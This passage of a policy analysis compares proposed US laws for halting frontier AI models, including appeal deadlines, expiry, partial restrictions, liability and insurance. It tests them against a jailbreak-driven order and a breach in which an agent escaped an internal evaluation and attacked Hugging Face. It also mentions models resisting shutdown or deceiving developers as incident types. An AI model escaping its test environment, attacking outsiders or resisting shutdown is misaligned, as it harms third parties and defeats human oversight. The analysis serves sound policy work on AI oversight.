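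Committees can hold hearings and embarrass officials, but they can't lift the order. When the president's party controls Congress, its committee leaders may not want to do even that.

### How an order ends

An expiry date keeps a temporary halt from becoming permanent through neglect, because officials must either justify the halt again or let it end. It would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the 19-day stoppage was shorter than any of the proposed limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by a final order could keep a model offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. A leading model typically stays ahead of its competitors for about seven weeks, or just over a third of that time.

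If a model could help someone make a pathogen, it will be just as dangerous on day 31, after the order expires, and a distracted agency might miss the renewal. Officials might also renew every order by copying the old one. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding based on current facts for each renewal, and it requires the Secretary to lift an order early once the developer meets its conditions.

Expiry matters less if someone independent can overturn a bad order quickly. American aviation law has a working example. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends or revokes a certificate, such as a pilot's or an airline's, it can make the order effective immediately by declaring an emergency. Section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code then sets the timetable:

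1. The certificate holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency.
2. The Board has five days to decide. If it finds no emergency, it suspends the order while the case continues.
3. The Board must decide the full appeal within 60 days of hearing from the FAA that there is an emergency.

On that timetable, Anthropic would have had a first ruling on the 12 June order by 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 returned. Five days is not long to assess a jailbreak, though, and no independent body has as much experience with AI as the Board has with aviation. The timetable also doesn't cover every aviation order. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under a broader emergency power that doesn't have these deadlines, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

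The AI Kill Switch Act has the same first two deadlines, 48 hours and five days, but no independent reviewer. The company would petition the department that issued the order, and if the department didn't answer in time, the petition would count as denied. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

The FRONTIER Act is slower still. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and carries the burden of proof. These rules protect the developer, but the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Courts may not review the provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could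 wait a month before a judge considered the evidence. A halt as short as June's would probably end before any court could review it.

### Orders short of a full halt

Officials who can only choose between doing nothing and shutting a model down will sometimes shut down too much. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order any proportionate action, such as cutting off one account. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider whether to require that companies can slow a system down, disable one ability or move users to an earlier version. An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover particular users or uses, or apply only while certain safeguards were missing. In June, officials could have used a power like this to restrict only Fable 5's hacking-related abilities, so that hospitals and software companies could keep using the rest of the model.

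Partial restrictions, however, depend on the developer's filters, which a jailbreak can defeat. They are also much easier to justify, so officials may order them far more often. A developer could end up with a dozen small restrictions on its model, none serious enough to be worth a lawsuit.

### The June order under two of the designs

LawAI argues that even if halting Fable 5 was right, doing so without due process and under powers not designed for AI was a serious problem that Congress should fix. Two of the designs would have treated the order very differently.

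The order would not have met the requirements of the AI Kill Switch Act. The act requires an incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", such as a system resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. Amazon's researchers had shown that they could get past Fable's safeguards, but no known incident had followed. The bill covers only incidents that have already happened, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) suggests a wider power by referring to systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm.

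The act would still not have protected Anthropic. It does not change export controls, so the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter.

The Atlantic Council reforms would have applied to that letter. BIS would first have needed a written finding from CAISI, whose researchers, according to Anthropic, thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. It would then have needed to show broad, ongoing harm, and nobody has reported any. The order would almost certainly have failed to meet one of these requirements. If it had met both, officials would have had to notify Congress by 14 June, and the order would have expired on 12 July unless they renewed it.

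Requiring ongoing harm would have led to a good result if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claims, but it would also have prevented officials from stopping a model that was about to cause its first disaster. Requiring officials to find that severe harm is likely would be a better test, even though it gives them more discretion.

Of the bills with published text, only the FRONTIER Act is designed to stop officials from using older powers instead. The act would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any order issued on that ground outside the act would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

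That wording leaves a large gap. The clause would not apply to an official who claimed a lesser danger, such as an ordinary national security concern. The Commerce Department could therefore argue that it could still use export controls against a model that was worrying but not catastrophic. So the weaker the alleged danger, the easier it might be to avoid the act's safeguards. A better clause would cover every federal restriction on a model's release for safety or security reasons.

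The FRONTIER Act also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's best argument, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, would have counted. One part of the definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", which favours a developer whose rivals' models offer the same help. Another part excludes only information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model". On that reading, the argument would not have helped Anthropic.

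### The Hugging Face breach as a test of coverage

The attack on Hugging Face raises a different problem, because it began inside OpenAI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased model, and quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident arose in an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The text of the Kill Switch Act fits this breach badly, although the Act seems made for such a case. Its sponsors introduced it days after the breach became public, but the printed text is dated 13 July.

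The first difficulty is that the exception for testing can be read in two ways. The breach was not a covered incident if the exception includes anything that starts in a test, but it was one if the exception includes only what stays inside the test, because the agent attacked a real company. The AI Kill Switch Act gives some support to the narrower reading, since it defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agent had left that environment. But the exception also mentions "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

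The bill may also fail to cover the unreleased model. It applies to companies that offer "such technology" to outsiders and earn at least $500 million from it, and an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. The department could reply that the GPT model in the combination had plenty of both, or that "such technology" refers to the company's AI systems in general. A court might accept either argument, but a sentence extending the act to internal use would settle the matter.

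The Atlantic Council reforms concern public access to deployed models, so they would neither have allowed nor prevented an order. Anthropic's framework has a similar gap. Developers would have to discuss riskier internal models in their reports, but the remedies are fines for deployment, bans on further deployment and limits on deployed models. The framework might not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would have had to report the breach if it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

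The FRONTIER Act handles the case best. It explicitly covers development and internal use, and it counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe one had happened. The Secretary could then have suspended the tests or the model, but he would have had to argue that the next escape might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. As far as anyone has reported, the first escape did not come close to causing that much harm.

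### What procedure cannot fix

None of these rules works on officials who are willing to ignore them. The Atlantic Council concedes that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, though it gives companies and courts a standard to enforce. Informal pressure is even harder to control. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it had no order to appeal. The FRONTIER Act arguably covers such requests, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. But declaring a request unenforceable changes little when nobody was enforcing it, and a developer afraid to refuse officials will probably be afraid to sue them.

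Courts may also accept the government's word on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would send every challenge to the federal district court in Washington, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit, and judges could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. They would ask whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the order, which is much easier to show than that he was right.

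Some dangers will develop too quickly for any of these measures to help. OpenAI discovered June's Medicare intrusion only in a later search of its records, so no deadline for officials could have helped. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. The act's other main requirement may be more useful. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend a suspicious account, and they could do so within minutes without waiting for an order. This works only for systems that a company runs, not for open-weight models that others have downloaded.

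A developer might find it profitable to pay the FRONTIER Act's fines and keep selling. Fable 5 probably earned Anthropic around $20 million a day in July, twice the bill's daily fine for a single violation. The bill therefore also provides for court injunctions and prison sentences.

### Liability and insurance

Legislators could avoid most of these problems by making developers pay for the harm they cause instead of letting officials halt models. Courts would assess damage that had already happened, so officials wouldn't have to predict it and couldn't threaten anyone with a halt. Crowell & Moring lists two bills that do this, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. The Senate draft would create a duty of care, which might help courts decide what counts as negligence, but Stan's account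 doesn't cover who could enforce it.

Liability works well for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim survives, can count its losses and can sue a rich defendant. It works much less well for a catastrophe whose damage would exceed the developer's assets. In the earlier example, a developer with assets of 100 released its model for a gain of 3, despite a 1% chance of causing harm worth 1,000.

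Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap. If the law required the developer to carry cover of 500, an insurer that agreed with the 1% estimate would charge at least 5. The developer could still lose its own 100 if the harm exceeded the cover, which adds an expected loss of about 1. Releasing the model would then cost the developer about 6 for a gain of 3, so it would hold the model back without a government order. The insurer would also have a reason to demand good tests, since it would pay for mistakes.

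The chance of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. Insurers price car accidents from millions of past claims, but there has never been an AI catastrophe to learn from. If the insurer put the chance at 0.1%, the premium would fall to 0.5 and the total cost of release to 1.5, and the developer would go ahead. A cautious insurer might refuse to cover the model at any price. A private company would then, in effect, have halted the release with no written finding, no notice to Congress and perhaps no appeal.

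The United States has long combined liability rules with safety regulation in nuclear power. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has covered liability for reactor accidents through insurance and a cap on what the industry has to pay. Congress never treated the Act as a substitute for safety regulation, and operators still need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Some proposals for AI would likewise combine the two approaches. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group whose plan Lau and colleagues describe, wants both a power to halt catastrophically risky models and new liability rules. Anthropic argues that complying with federal safety rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. This would keep some pressure on developers if the agency was too timid or too friendly with them to act. The FRONTIER Act leaves general state laws in place, so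 people could still sue a developer for negligence. But it would protect the licensed organisations that check the largest developers' safety work, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. This immunity may persuade more evaluators to enter the market, but it would also leave careless ones with little to fear from the people their mistakes had harmed.
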